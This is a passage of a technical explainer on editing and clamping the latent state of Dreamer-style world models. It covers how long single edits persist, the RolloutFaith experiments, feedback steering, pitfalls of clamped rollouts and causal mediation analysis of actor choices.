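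Liu and Chen tried between 1 and 32 directions on three models. Four was the smallest number that passed on at least two of them, while one and two directions failed. They then fixed the whole procedure and applied it to three newly trained models, having decided beforehand that two passes out of three would count as a replication. The success rates were:

| New model | Runs without contact | Runs with contact | Result |
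|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | fail |

The procedure met the rule, but three models are too few to estimate with much confidence how often it would work on others. The controls make the two passes more convincing. Random vectors of the same length failed on all three new models, and applying the edit to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also didn't produce the intended result.

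Liu and Chen also reused the directions and the map from step 7 at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 without refitting, and two of the three models passed at each step. This is evidence that a vector can still work within a few steps of the one at which the researcher computed it.

They also requested changes to a disc's horizontal and vertical speed together, although they had fitted the map only on changes to one at a time. For the models in the main experiment, the median success rate was 90.1%, compared with 97.0% for encoding the edited observation. But the true state differences did not add up well. The median error was 0.624, on a scale where 0 means that the combined difference equals the sum of the separate ones and 2 is the worst possible score. So a sum of vectors can produce good predictions even when it isn't the change the encoder would have made.

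The training data may have helped. Half of the runs used to train these models contained an edited velocity, whereas Dreamer normally learns from recorded episodes without such edits. Liu and Chen also trained models on unedited runs alone, which is closer to how Dreamer learns. The state differences in those models were less additive, with a median error of 0.858, and Liu and Chen did not test the four-direction patch on them.

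Attempts to edit position instead of velocity failed. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate of a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, in an arena where the disc's centre can move across 9.5 units. On all three models tested, the intended patch passed the basic prediction test, but so did a random vector of the same length and no patch. The intended patch did not beat these controls by the required margin on any model, so its good predictions were not evidence that it had moved the disc. The shifts may have been too small for the test to distinguish a good edit from none.

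Even for velocity, the model does not store motion separately in the four directions. In the models from the main experiment, a linear approximation of the recurrent update kept only about 1.6% of a patch's squared effect within those directions after one step. The rest spread into the other 188 dimensions of the state. The edit would therefore seem to have almost vanished if we measured only the original four directions after that step, even though the model went on predicting the edited motion.

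## How long does a single edit last?

How long an edit lasts depends largely on what the model receives afterwards. An agent acting in its environment gets a new image at every step, and each image can contradict the edit. During an imagined rollout, the model gets no new observations that could correct it. The four-direction patch in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* kept shaping the model's predictions, but that model received no observations after the edit.

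### With new images and without them

Suppose the toy agent is at h = −0.5, the sign points right, and a researcher sets h to +0.5 once. The table shows how the memory changes with and without this edit. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses the mean of z, P(z = +1) − P(z = −1), in place of each draw.

| Steps after the edit | Real images: edited h | Real images: unedited h | Gap | Imagination: edited h | Imagination: unedited h | Gap |
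|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.22 | −0.60 | 0.82 | +0.49 | −0.49 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.68 | 0.66 | +0.49 | −0.49 | 0.97 |
| 4 | −0.36 | −0.79 | 0.43 | +0.47 | −0.47 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.73 | −0.91 | 0.18 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 |

With real images, the edited memory's leftward lean falls from +0.50 to −0.01 in two steps. In imagination, it is still 0.45 after eight steps. The drop with real images overstates how fast the edit fades, because each right-pointing image also pushes the unedited memory further right. The gap between the edited and unedited runs is the better measure, and it shrinks by just under a fifth per step.

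Writing Δ for the difference between the edited and unedited runs, the toy memory follows

Δ next h = 0.8 · Δh + 0.2 · Δz

When the sign is in view, the encoder gives both runs nearly the same z, so the last term almost vanishes and the gap decays by a factor of about 0.8. In imagination, the edited memory raises the predicted probability of a left-pointing sign. The model draws z from this prediction and feeds it back into the memory, which keeps renewing the edit.

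With the toy memory's update gate of 0.2, the gap halves in about three steps if z doesn't affect it. With a gate of 0.01, that takes 69 steps. In a trained unit, the gate varies between coordinates and from step to step, so an edit could fade quickly in some coordinates and last for most of an episode in others.

Images also correct only what they show. When the sign is out of view, the toy agent's numbers are the same as in imagination. An edit to the memory of a sign the agent has already passed could therefore last many steps, even while the agent receives real images. An edit to something always in view, such as the agent's own position, is less likely to last.

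The effect on behaviour can outlast the edit in the state. With real images, the edit raises P(go left) by 0.40 at first, by 0.27 one step later and by only 0.02 after eight steps. But if the agent reaches the junction on the first step and turns left, it stays in the left corridor even after the edit fades from its memory.

Replacing z by its mean hides how much individual runs differ. When z is sampled instead, eight imagined steps starting from +0.5 can end anywhere between −0.75 and +0.92, with an average somewhat below 0.45. *ELVIS* (2026), which plans with an RSSM, notes that sampled rollouts diverge over long horizons and form several distinct high-reward groups. An average over such groups may not resemble any single run.

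An edit can even grow on its own. If the toy agent's forecasts depended more strongly on its memory, with P(z = +1) = s(4h) instead of s(2h), the memory would rise from +0.5 to 0.82 after eight imagined steps. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues show that a small edit's influence generally fades geometrically if every step shrinks small differences in the state by at least a fixed factor. If some steps stretch those differences, the influence can persist, grow or change sign. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) points out that work on Dreamer-style agents rarely reports a measure of this stretching, so researchers will usually have to measure it themselves to predict how long an edit should last.

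There is only indirect evidence on how quickly real images correct a trained Dreamer's state. *VIGOR* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to visual changes, points out that a disturbed image can also affect version 3's later recurrent states. A bad image can therefore alter the memory by the same route that a good image corrects it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) used a Dreamer variant that must estimate the present from old images. Its reconstructions of the present became blurrier as the delay grew, which the paper attributes to greater uncertainty about the current state. This is consistent with fresh images keeping the state accurate, but neither paper edited h and measured how long it took to recover.

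### An edit can move without fading

Chen and Liu, who built the four-direction patch, studied it further in a second paper, *Compact but Moving* (2026). They asked whether the edit, after leaving its original four directions, had dispersed into the state at random or still had a simple structure.

They predicted how the edit would affect later states using the Jacobian of the recurrent update, a matrix that shows how much a tiny change in each number of the state changes each number of the next state. Multiplying the four starting directions by the Jacobian from each successive step of the unedited run gives four new directions at every step.

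In the three models studied most closely, the original directions held only 1% to 14% of the edit's squared size after one step. The moving directions held 87% to 97% after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve, so the edit stayed close to a small, turning set of directions rather than dispersing.

Chen and Liu then tested whether the part of the change they could predict was enough to produce the patch's benefit. At a later step, they took the unedited state, added the change that the Jacobians predicted, and let the model continue. On a scale where 0 is the unedited prediction and 1 is the full benefit of the original patch, the median result ranged from 0.74 to 1.03 across nine models and two kinds of trajectory. Three models with a different recurrent unit, an LSTM, gave 0.89 to 0.99, although for those they built the starting edit from the state after a real edited observation.

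A direction in Dreamer's h that represents "the sign points left" at step 10 may not represent it at step 15. This is a reason to recompute the directions at each step, or to measure predictions or actions instead.

The linear approximation has limits even in these small models. When Chen and Liu used a single Jacobian-based estimate to predict how the full patch would change the next eight predictions, the typical error was between 19% and 116% of the actual change. The models also received coordinates instead of images, drew no random samples and had no actor.

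### A persistence test on Dreamer

The most direct evidence on Dreamer comes from *RolloutFaith*, the study in which Yao and colleagues compared copying with probe-based editing. Its main purpose was to find out whether an improvement at the edited step survives once the editing stops. The procedure was:

1. Run the model on real images, 64 frames in Dreamer's case, then let it predict four steps without images or edits.
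2. Edit its internal state once, while it produces the next prediction.
3. Let it predict eight more steps without further edits.
4. Do the same without the edit, using the same actions and the same random numbers, and score both sets of predicted images against the real ones.

They tested three world models: version 3 of Dreamer, the diffusion model DIAMOND, and STORM, which draws a categorical z as Dreamer does but uses a transformer for memory. They took 229 moments to edit from 133 episodes or game levels across the three tasks. The score is the accuracy of the predicted map tiles in Crafter, the overlap between the predicted and real cart and pole in Cartpole, and the accuracy of the predicted terrain in CoinRun.

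With Q(k) for the score k steps after the edit, the two main measures are

immediate gain = Q_edited(0) − Q_unedited(0)

sustained gain = average of Q_edited(k) − Q_unedited(k) over k = 1 to 8

Yao and colleagues fitted ten editors that computed the correction using only information available at the moment of the edit. Some added an average difference, others used probes, and the rest learned a correction from examples. The comparison was a reference patch, which copied in the activation that the model computes from the real image at that moment. This patch shows how much a good edit at that place could achieve, but it can't be used to correct a prediction when the real image is unknown.

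In version 3, the edits changed the prior's logits for z and left h alone. The reference patch replaced the prior logits with posterior logits for all 32 variables, each with 16 options, before the model mixed in the uniform distribution and drew a sample, so it is much like giving the model one real image in the middle of an imagined rollout.

Its gains, in percentage points over the unedited prediction, were:

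| Task | At the edit | Average, steps 1 to 8 | At step 8 | Average, steps 9 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | +2.71 | +1.24 | +0.74 | +0.60 |
| Cartpole | +0.52 | +0.92 | +0.91 | +1.22 |
| CoinRun | +1.06 | +1.20 | +1.18 | +0.61 |

The last column comes from a longer run that used only one moment per episode or level, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, information from a single image kept improving the predictions for many steps on all three tasks. The 95% intervals for the first three columns all exclude zero, though the interval for Crafter at step 8 barely does (0.01 to 1.51).

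On Cartpole and CoinRun, the sustained gain is larger than the immediate one, even without further edits. The gain compares the edited run with an unedited one, so it grows whenever the unedited run deteriorates faster. A gain can therefore last even when the repair does not, as in an example from STORM. In one CoinRun level, the reference patch raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, lower than before the patch, but the unedited run had dropped to 61.3%.

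The reference patch had a positive sustained gain in all nine combinations of model and task. Dreamer's gains were the smallest on each task, at 0.9 to 1.2 points, compared with 3.4 to 8.9 for STORM and 4.1 to 10.8 for DIAMOND. On CoinRun, this may be partly because there was less to repair. On the levels used for development, version 3's unedited predictions were already correct for 94% of the terrain, compared with 91% for STORM and 82% for DIAMOND.

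In another control, the researchers took the reference image for Crafter from eight steps earlier. The immediate gain fell from +2.71 to −0.48, so the patch initially did harm. The sustained gain fell from +1.24 to +0.42 but stayed positive. Some of the later benefit evidently doesn't require an up-to-date image, perhaps because much of Crafter's landscape stays the same from one moment to the next.

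### The fitted editors, and an exception on Cartpole

Most of the fitted editors did little for version 3. On Crafter, none of the ten had a sustained gain that was clearly different from zero. On CoinRun, the best one reached +0.38 points. A likely cause is that the researchers had only 15 to 36 moments per task for fitting. Across all three models, 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task did worse on new episodes or levels than on the validation data, and 25 went from helpful to harmful. These failures are better evidence of how hard it is to learn an edit from a few examples than of what Dreamer's state can hold.

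Fitted editors had a larger sustained gain than the reference patch in only one of the nine combinations, version 3 on Cartpole. There, the reference patch gained +0.92 points, two of the ten editors gained slightly more (+1.02 and +1.09), and a third, LoReFT, gained +3.22. LoReFT learns a few directions in the state and how far to move along each, and Yao and colleagues trained it to reduce the pixel error of the edited prediction. Its sustained gain was larger than its immediate gain of +2.57, and at step 8 its gain was +3.91. When the reference patch was rescaled to the size of LoReFT's edit, its sustained gain was +1.18, and a random edit of that size gained +0.24. LoReFT beat the reference patch with each of the three sets of random numbers, so chance doesn't explain its lead.

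LoReFT's gain probably did not come from a better way of correcting the pole's position. In another control in the appendix, the researchers gave each editor the position and angle already in the model's prediction as the target, so that no change was needed. LoReFT's sustained gain was again +3.22. The editor seems to have learned a general improvement to this model's Cartpole predictions, which it applied whatever the target. If so, the gain shows that an edit to z can have a large and lasting effect, but not that a researcher can use one to set a chosen position.

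### Which part of the state carries the edit forward?

To find out how an edit persists, Yao and colleagues let the model run for one step after the edit, then replaced h, z or both with the values from the unedited run. They compared the resulting predictions over steps 9 to 24. Restoring both h and z reproduced the unedited predictions exactly, which confirmed that nothing else carried the edit.

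The same test on the toy agent takes a few lines. In imagination, at h = −0.5, suppose the unedited run draws z = −1 and the researcher sets z to +1. The next h is then −0.2 instead of −0.6. If we again replace later draws of z by their mean, the memories one step after that are −0.20 and −0.59, a gap of 0.39. Restoring part of the state in between gives:

| Restored one step after the edit | Gap in h one step later |
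|---|---|
| nothing | 0.39 |
| z | 0.32 |
| h, keeping the z computed from the edited h | 0.07 |
| h, with z computed again | 0 |

The third row shows what Yao and colleagues did. A little of the edit survives because z came from the edited memory, h, before the researcher restored h. If a paper reports only that h was restored, readers can't tell whether the surviving part of the edit should be small or exactly zero.

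The trained model behaved in a similar way. The table shows version 3's average gain over steps 9 to 24, in percentage points:

| Task and edit | Nothing restored | z restored | h restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, reference patch | +0.60 | +0.47 | +0.17 |
| Cartpole, reference patch | +1.22 | +1.09 | +0.12 |
| CoinRun, reference patch | +0.61 | +0.62 | +0.04 |
| Cartpole, LoReFT | +4.75 | +4.74 | +0.20 |

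An edit made to z persisted almost entirely through h. The equations of an RSSM make this likely, because the edited z reaches later steps only through the next h. Replacing the next z removes only that one sample, and the edited h still influences all later ones. The experiment also shows that version 3 keeps the information in h for many steps.

Restoring only one part also creates a combination of h and z that the model may never produce by itself, and this mismatch could do damage unrelated to the edit. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random edits of equal size. On Cartpole, the loss from restoring h was 1.10 points after the reference patch and 0.15 after a random edit, and the 95% interval for the difference (0.41 to 1.49) excludes zero. For Dreamer, they ran this control only on Cartpole, so the result is less certain on Crafter and CoinRun, where the effects were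 already small.

The edit's effect carried forward differently in the other models. DIAMOND has no recurrent memory and computes each image from the previous four. On Crafter, restoring the newest of these images cut the reference patch's later gain from 5.43 points to 0.01, while restoring the other three only cut it to 5.40. In STORM, the effect depended on both z and the transformer's stored history. On Cartpole, restoring z cut the gain from 5.54 points to 2.44, and restoring the history cut it to 2.74. Evidence about how long an edit lasts in one kind of world model may therefore not apply to another.

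### Training an editor for later steps

LoReFT was trained to improve the edited prediction. The researchers wanted the improvement to last, so they trained a second version, Delayed LoReFT, on the average image error over the four predictions after the edit. They kept the world model's weights fixed and still applied the editor only once.

The results were mixed. Delayed LoReFT had a higher immediate gain than the original in three of the nine combinations, a higher sustained gain in five, and a higher gain over steps 17 to 24 in six. This is the pattern one would hope for, but some of the differences are tiny. For version 3, the sustained gains were:

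| Task | LoReFT | Delayed LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Cartpole | +3.22 | +3.46 |
| CoinRun | +0.30 | +0.14 |

Training an editor on later steps can help, but it does not make the editor reliable. It helped most clearly with DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 points to 3.24. On CoinRun, it turned DIAMOND's gain of 0.39 points into a loss of 1.17 and made the edited prediction itself 8.67 points worse than no edit.

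### Lasting predictions and lasting choices

All of these gains were measured in decoded images. Yao and colleagues had to keep the actions fixed in both runs to compare the predictions with the real images that followed. The recorded actions came from the actor in Crafter and Cartpole and from a random schedule in CoinRun, and the actor never received an edited state. The study therefore shows how long an edit changes what version 3 predicts, but not whether it would change what the agent does.

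An edit's effects on the memory h and on the agent's actions can fade at different rates. In the toy restoration example, setting z to +1 immediately raises P(go left) by 0.38, because the actor reads z directly. One step later the rise is 0.20, because the edit now affects the actor only through h and the new z that follows from it. The difference in h barely changes over the next step, going from 0.40 to 0.39. A trained actor might not respond to the altered part of h at all, or might respond only at a junction many steps later.

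Scoring images also misses anything that the decoder does not draw. The researchers had planned to track the ball in the game Breakout, but their detector found no ball in any of version 3's 1,992 predicted images, so they replaced the game with CoinRun. The state could still have contained information about the ball, but a score based on images cannot detect it.

If the actor chose its own actions in the edited rollout, a different action would lead to a different next h, so the two runs could keep moving apart after the original edit had faded. They would also soon depict situations with no matching real images to score against, and the imagined consequences of a changed action can be wrong, as Vakalis found for other world models. A simpler first step would be to use the recorded actions in both runs, pass each edited and unedited state to the actor, and save its action probabilities.

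## What does holding part of the state fixed through a rollout measure?

A one-off edit sets only the state a rollout starts from, and the model can change the new value at the next step. To find out what would happen if the agent kept remembering a left-pointing sign, the researcher has to write that memory back at every step. This repeated edit, called a clamp, holds the memory fixed for the whole rollout.

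### The clamping algorithm

Begin with a saved state, and enter the loop at step 2:

1. Compute the next h from the previous h, z and action.
2. If the clamp is on h, write the chosen values into it.
3. Draw z from the prior.
4. If the clamp is on z, write the chosen options into it.
5. Pass h and z to the actor, reward head and critic, and save their outputs.
6. Draw an action from the actor, and go back to step 1.

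A clamp can fix all of h, a few of its coordinates, or one variable of a categorical z. It can also fix only the component of h along one direction, such as the weight vector w of a probe for the sign. In that case, the researcher makes the smallest change to h at every step that returns the probe's output to its target, and the part of h orthogonal to w remains free to vary.

In step 6, the researcher can replay recorded actions instead, so that the clamp can't alter the rollout by changing the agent's route. Results may depend on which actions follow. Yao and colleagues split their Crafter data by how much the recorded actions varied. The sustained gain from their one-off reference patch on version 3 was 0.63 points when the actions varied less and 1.99 points when they varied more.

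A hook in WorldModelLens can act either before or after a named component, according to Challagundla and colleagues, and this choice changes the result of a clamp. Suppose the toy agent starts at h = −0.5 without images and the researcher clamps h at +0.5. P(go left) then depends on where in the loop the reset happens:

| When the researcher resets h | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
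| before the draw of z | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| after the draw of z, before the actor | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| after the actor | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With the late reset in the last row, the actor never receives the clamped value. It receives the memory after one more update, which is either 0.6 or 0.2. The three versions nearly agree by step 8 only because the toy memory changes slowly. In a rollout of one or two steps, the order of operations could determine whether the clamp seems to work.

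The natural baseline is a second clamp at the original value. Holding h at −0.5 gives P(go left) = 0.22 at every step, so the edited value raises that probability by 0.56. An unclamped run differs from the edited run in more than the value of h, because h can also change between steps.

### A clamp on z rewrites h

Clamping h leaves z free to respond, and the response is part of the 0.78. Clamping z has a less obvious side effect, because z is an input to the next h. If the researcher holds z at +1 from h = −0.5, the memory after k steps is

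h = 1 − 1.5 · 0.8ᵏ

| Step | h | P(go left) | P(go left) if the actor gets the model's own z | Chance of drawing z = +1 unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | +0.04 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | +0.39 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 8 | +0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The memory crosses zero at step 2 and leans strongly left by step 8, although the researcher never edits it directly. In the fourth column, the researcher resets z after the actor reads it, so only the recurrent network receives the clamped value. P(go left) still reaches 0.87, so by then the changed memory accounts for most of the effect.

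So a paper that clamps z and reports the action at step 8 has mostly measured the actor's response to h. A researcher can measure the response to z alone by clamping h at −0.5 and z at +1, which keeps P(go left) at 0.50 throughout. Clamping only z probably has a similar effect in version 3, where Yao and colleagues found that even a one-off edit to z persisted almost entirely through h.

The last column shows how much the clamp overrides the model. At the start, the model would have drawn z = +1 only 27% of the time without the clamp, but by step 8 it usually would have. For a clamp on h, the equivalent measure is the size of each reset. Holding the toy memory at +0.5 in imagination takes an average correction of only 0.01 per step, compared with 0.28 when real images keep showing a right-pointing sign. A sudden large correction is worth investigating because it marks a step where the model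 predicted a change and the clamp cancelled it.

### Correcting part of the way

A clamp removes the whole gap between the current value and the target. Feedback steering removes a fraction of it, K:

new value = old value + K · (target − old value)

This is a clamp when K = 1 and has no effect when K = 0. In the toy agent with right-pointing images, K = 0.5 and a target of +0.5, the memory settles at about 0.26, between the target and what the images indicate.

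Adding a fixed vector at every step does not limit the state in this way. An addition of 0.28 holds the toy memory at +0.5 while the images push it in the opposite direction. In imagination there are no images to counteract the addition, so the same 0.28 takes the average memory past 1, outside its possible range, in two steps.

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) compared feedback control to steering with fixed vectors in robot models that predict both video and actions by gradually removing noise. For each model, they found the direction that separated activations in normal runs from those in runs with a moved camera, a displaced gripper or a noisy image. Their controller measures how far the current activation is from a target along this direction and corrects it in proportion to that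 distance. It sets the strength of the correction by balancing the remaining error against the correction's size.

The table gives the average rate of success on simulated handling tasks:

| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
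| DiT4DiT | gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Feedback outperformed the fixed vector in seven of the eight rows, but most of the averages have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so several of these leads could be due to chance. The last row is the clearest case of a fixed vector steering too strongly: it lowered LingBot-VA's average by 21 points, while feedback lowered it by only 3. Hong and colleagues had predicted that LingBot-VA would be hard to steer because its activations for normal and disturbed runs were barely separable along a few directions.

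These models are diffusion transformers without an h or z. The corrections repeat across layers and denoising steps each time the model computes the robot's actions, while a Dreamer clamp repeats across time steps. The study supports correcting in proportion to the error, but it doesn't show how a clamp would behave over a long Dreamer rollout.

### A clamped rollout cannot explain a real action

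A standard Dreamer does not use imagined rollouts when it acts, so nothing that happens in a clamped rollout can have helped cause the agent to turn right at a junction.

Clamping h at +0.5 during a rollout tests a hypothetical condition in which the actor's memory leans left and it receives no images. The rollout shows that this actor would usually go left under that condition, and what reward the model predicts.

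This limit comes from using imagination. If a researcher instead clamps h while the agent acts on real images, the actor receives the clamped state before each real move. In the toy agent with a right-pointing sign, this holds P(go left) at 0.52, whereas a one-off edit would have almost no effect after eight steps. Surprise also stays at 1.08 nats, because every new image conflicts with the memory that the researcher keeps restoring.

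The predicted return is also clearer when reported in two parts: the sum of the predicted rewards during the clamp, and the critic's estimate of what follows. In version 1, Hafner and colleagues estimate the value of an imagined state by adding up predicted rewards for some number of steps, adding the critic's value for the state reached, and averaging such estimates over different numbers of steps. The critic learned from unclamped rollouts, so its value is the return expected if the clamp ends there. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the critic's value after 15 steps still has a weight of 0.86.

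### Agents that act on their rollouts

In some related agents, the rollout does help choose the action, so holding part of the state fixed during the rollout can test what the choice depended on. PlaNet, described by Hafner and colleagues, has no actor. Before each action, it draws many candidate action sequences, runs one imagined rollout for each, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then draws new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats the process several times. The agent carries out only the first action of the resulting plan.

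If a researcher clamps the state inside these imagined futures and leaves the estimate of the present alone, any change in PlaNet's action must have come through the rollouts. An unchanged action is harder to interpret, because the clamp may have altered the predicted returns without changing which action ranks highest. For example, if the clamp raises the predicted return of going left from 3 to 8 and that of going right from 2 to 7, the planner still goes left.

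*Dream and Search to Control* (Koul, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) added search to Dreamer. In the simpler of its two methods, the agent samples 100 actions from its actor and 50 at random, runs a 10-step rollout from each, and picks the action with the highest estimated return. The other method builds a search tree. Both generally learned from less data than plain Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks, with sensor readings as input instead of images. The agent used the search while exploring, so holding part of the state fixed in those rollouts can explain only the actions it chose during exploration.

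Latent shielding uses rollouts to block unsafe actions. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) gave a Dreamer agent an extra network that labels each combination of h and z as safe or unsafe. The actor proposes an action, and the shield simulates several futures that begin with it. If the share of futures containing an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds one with a safe future. If there is none, it picks an action at random.

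The threshold hides small effects. If it is 25% and a clamp raises the share of unsafe futures from 10% to 20%, the action stays the same. Saving the share itself avoids this. A clamp can also trigger the veto without any imagined accident, if the safety network reacts to the clamped numbers themselves. Applying the same clamp to states known to be safe would reveal that.

The rollouts may also matter less as training goes on. In the method of He and colleagues, a penalty replaces the reward whenever the agent breaks a safety rule, so the actor learns to avoid unsafe actions and the shield intervenes less often. Their algorithm records each intervention, and these are the only cases in which the shield replaced the actor's choice.

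### Retraining the actor under a clamp

A researcher can also apply the clamp while the actor is learning, by copying the trained actor and critic, keeping the world model fixed, and continuing to train both copies on clamped rollouts. The result shows what the actor would have learned if the clamped condition had always held, rather than how the existing actor responds to it.

In the toy agent, suppose h is always +0.5 during retraining. The original rule, P(go left) = s(2h + z), then gives the same probabilities as s(1 + z), which ignores the memory. Because the two rules behave identically during retraining, the actor may end up with either. Back in the environment, with h at −0.5 and z at −1, the original rule goes left with probability 0.12 and the second rule with probability 0.50. The retraining causes this difference, so it isn't evidence about the original actor's memory.

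Clamping also removes part of the learning signal. Version 1 improves its actor by tracing how each action affects later imagined states and their values. If the clamp writes a constant into some coordinates, no action can affect them, so the actor gets no credit for actions that would have changed them. For example, an actor retrained with "key held" clamped gets no credit for changing that part of the state by picking up a key.

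Further training would probably change the actor somewhat even without a clamp, so a fair comparison needs a second copy trained for the same amount of time on ordinary rollouts, with several runs of each.

### A key that never runs out

Clamping goes wrong most clearly when the clamped condition ought to end. Imagine a corridor with two locked doors, each worth a reward of 1 when it opens, and a key that disappears after one use. The agent starts without a key, and the researcher wants to know what a key would be worth to it. If the world model is accurate and the actor tries every door, the possible edits give these results:

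| Edit | Doors opened | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| set "key held" once, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| clamp "key held" throughout | 2 | 2 |
| clamp "key held" until the first door opens | 1 | 1 |

The full clamp doubles the value of the key because it blocks the loss of the key, a consequence the model should predict. That value is correct for a key that never runs out, but the researcher asked about an ordinary key.

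For an ordinary key, a one-off edit is better if the model remembers the key until the agent reaches the door. If the edit fades too early, the researcher can hold the key fixed in the state and release it when a probe or the decoded image shows the door opening. That signal also comes from the edited rollout, so the researcher should check the moment of release in a few examples.

A trained model may make a larger error than counting one extra door. If no recorded episode showed a held key and an open door together, the held key might lead the model to predict that the door is closed again, and the agent could then collect the same reward repeatedly. Counting how often each door opens in the decoded rollout would reveal this. A one-step spike in the size of the reset would also show when the model predicted that the key was gone.

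### When to trust an imagined return

A clamp can easily lead the model into situations that are rare in its training data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that this is where world models tend to produce plausible but false futures. They trained a transformer similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks and distinguished three kinds of failure:

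- The model misreads the scene from the start, for example by reconstructing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one.
- The prediction barely depends on the action.
- The rollout departs from what is physically possible, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signs that don't require knowing the true outcome. The first decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes it again, and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how unstable the prediction is while the model removes noise from it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies between random seeds. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, the absolute correlation between each sign and the error of the predicted images was about 0.8.

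The decoding test also works on an RSSM, and Benfeghoul and colleagues used a variant of it to estimate future surprise in DreamerV3. For the key, the researcher would decode a clamped state, encode the resulting image, and check whether the new z still indicates a held key. Shuffling the actions between rollouts tests for the second kind of failure. If the predicted states hardly change, the researcher can't use the model to determine which action is better under the clamp.

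A good score on these tests is only weak reassurance, because the held-out sequences came from the training tasks and a clamp may take the rollout much further from those tasks. Vakalis found that disagreement among several models, another warning sign, ranked errors well near the training data but less reliably further from it. Image error is also a poor measure of whether a small key has disappeared.

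Accurate reward prediction also doesn't guarantee that a model predicts the task variables well or earns a high return. Of the five TD-MPC2 models that Vakalis compared, the largest was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the largest errors in the task variables and its actual return collapsed.

The model may also link the clamped condition to the wrong cause. *Do-JEPA* points out that a model trained on recorded behaviour can attribute an effect to the wrong variable without any increase in prediction error. If the recorded agents picked up a key only near a door, the model may have learned that holding a key means a door is near. Clamping "key held" would then make doors appear in the imagined future and raise the predicted return for a reason unrelated to what keys do.

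In a simulator, the researcher can check the predicted return directly by building the clamped condition into the environment. For the full clamp, the researcher gives the real agent a key that is never used up, runs the agent from the same starting states, and compares the reward it earns with the reward the model predicted.

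## What does a shift in the actor's choice say about why it acted?

Suppose a researcher edits a Dreamer agent's state to give it a memory of a left-pointing sign, and the agent then turns left at a junction where it used to turn right. If the two runs differ only in the edit, and the difference in turns holds over enough draws, then the edit caused the change. This doesn't show how the edit caused it. The edit may have reached the actor by an unexpected route, or changed something else in the state along with the memory.

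### The routes from an edit to an action

The episode's history can affect the action through h, either directly or by way of z, while the current image can affect the action only through z.

The total effect of an edit is the change in the action when everything computed after the edit can change too. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds a specified intermediate variable fixed. For an edit to h, that variable is z. In the toy edit of h from −0.5 to +0.5, the direct effect on P(go left) was 0.38 with or without an image. The total effect was 0.40 with the right-pointing sign in view and 0.56 without an image.

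We can't tell the routes apart by watching an unedited agent, because h and z usually agree. Déletang and colleagues built a small example of this problem, in which a red agent and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One leads, and the other copies it except for an occasional random step. Observation alone left the probability that blue leads at 0.5. When the researchers forced red to go left and blue went right, that probability rose to 0.82.

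### Two ways to hold z fixed

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher fixes the intermediate variable at a chosen value. For a natural direct effect, that variable stays at the value it would have had without the intervention. In Pearl's example, a drug works only together with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect, because without it the patient would take no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin whether or not the patient takes the drug.

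In a Dreamer agent, keeping the old draw of z gives the natural direct effect of an edit to h, and clamping z to a chosen option gives a controlled one. For the toy edit to +0.5, both are 0.38. They come apart when the researcher sets h from −0.5 to +1 without an image:

| Quantity | Change in P(go left) |
|---|---|
| total effect | 0.70 |
| natural direct effect, old z | 0.57 |
| controlled direct effect, z held at −1 | 0.61 |
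| controlled direct effect, z held at +1 | 0.45 |
| indirect effect, old h for the actor but z drawn from the new h | 0.23 |

With h′ for the edited memory, the natural direct effect is

Σ p(z | h) · [ π(left | h′, z) − π(left | h, z) ]

This is an average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how often the unedited agent draws each z.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.80, which is more than the total. With h at +1, the toy actor is already close to certain to go left, so changing z adds less. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models. In other models, the total is the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, keeping the new h but returning z to its old distribution lowers P(go left) by 0.14. Subtracting that change of -0.14 from the direct effect of 0.57 gives the total, apart from rounding.

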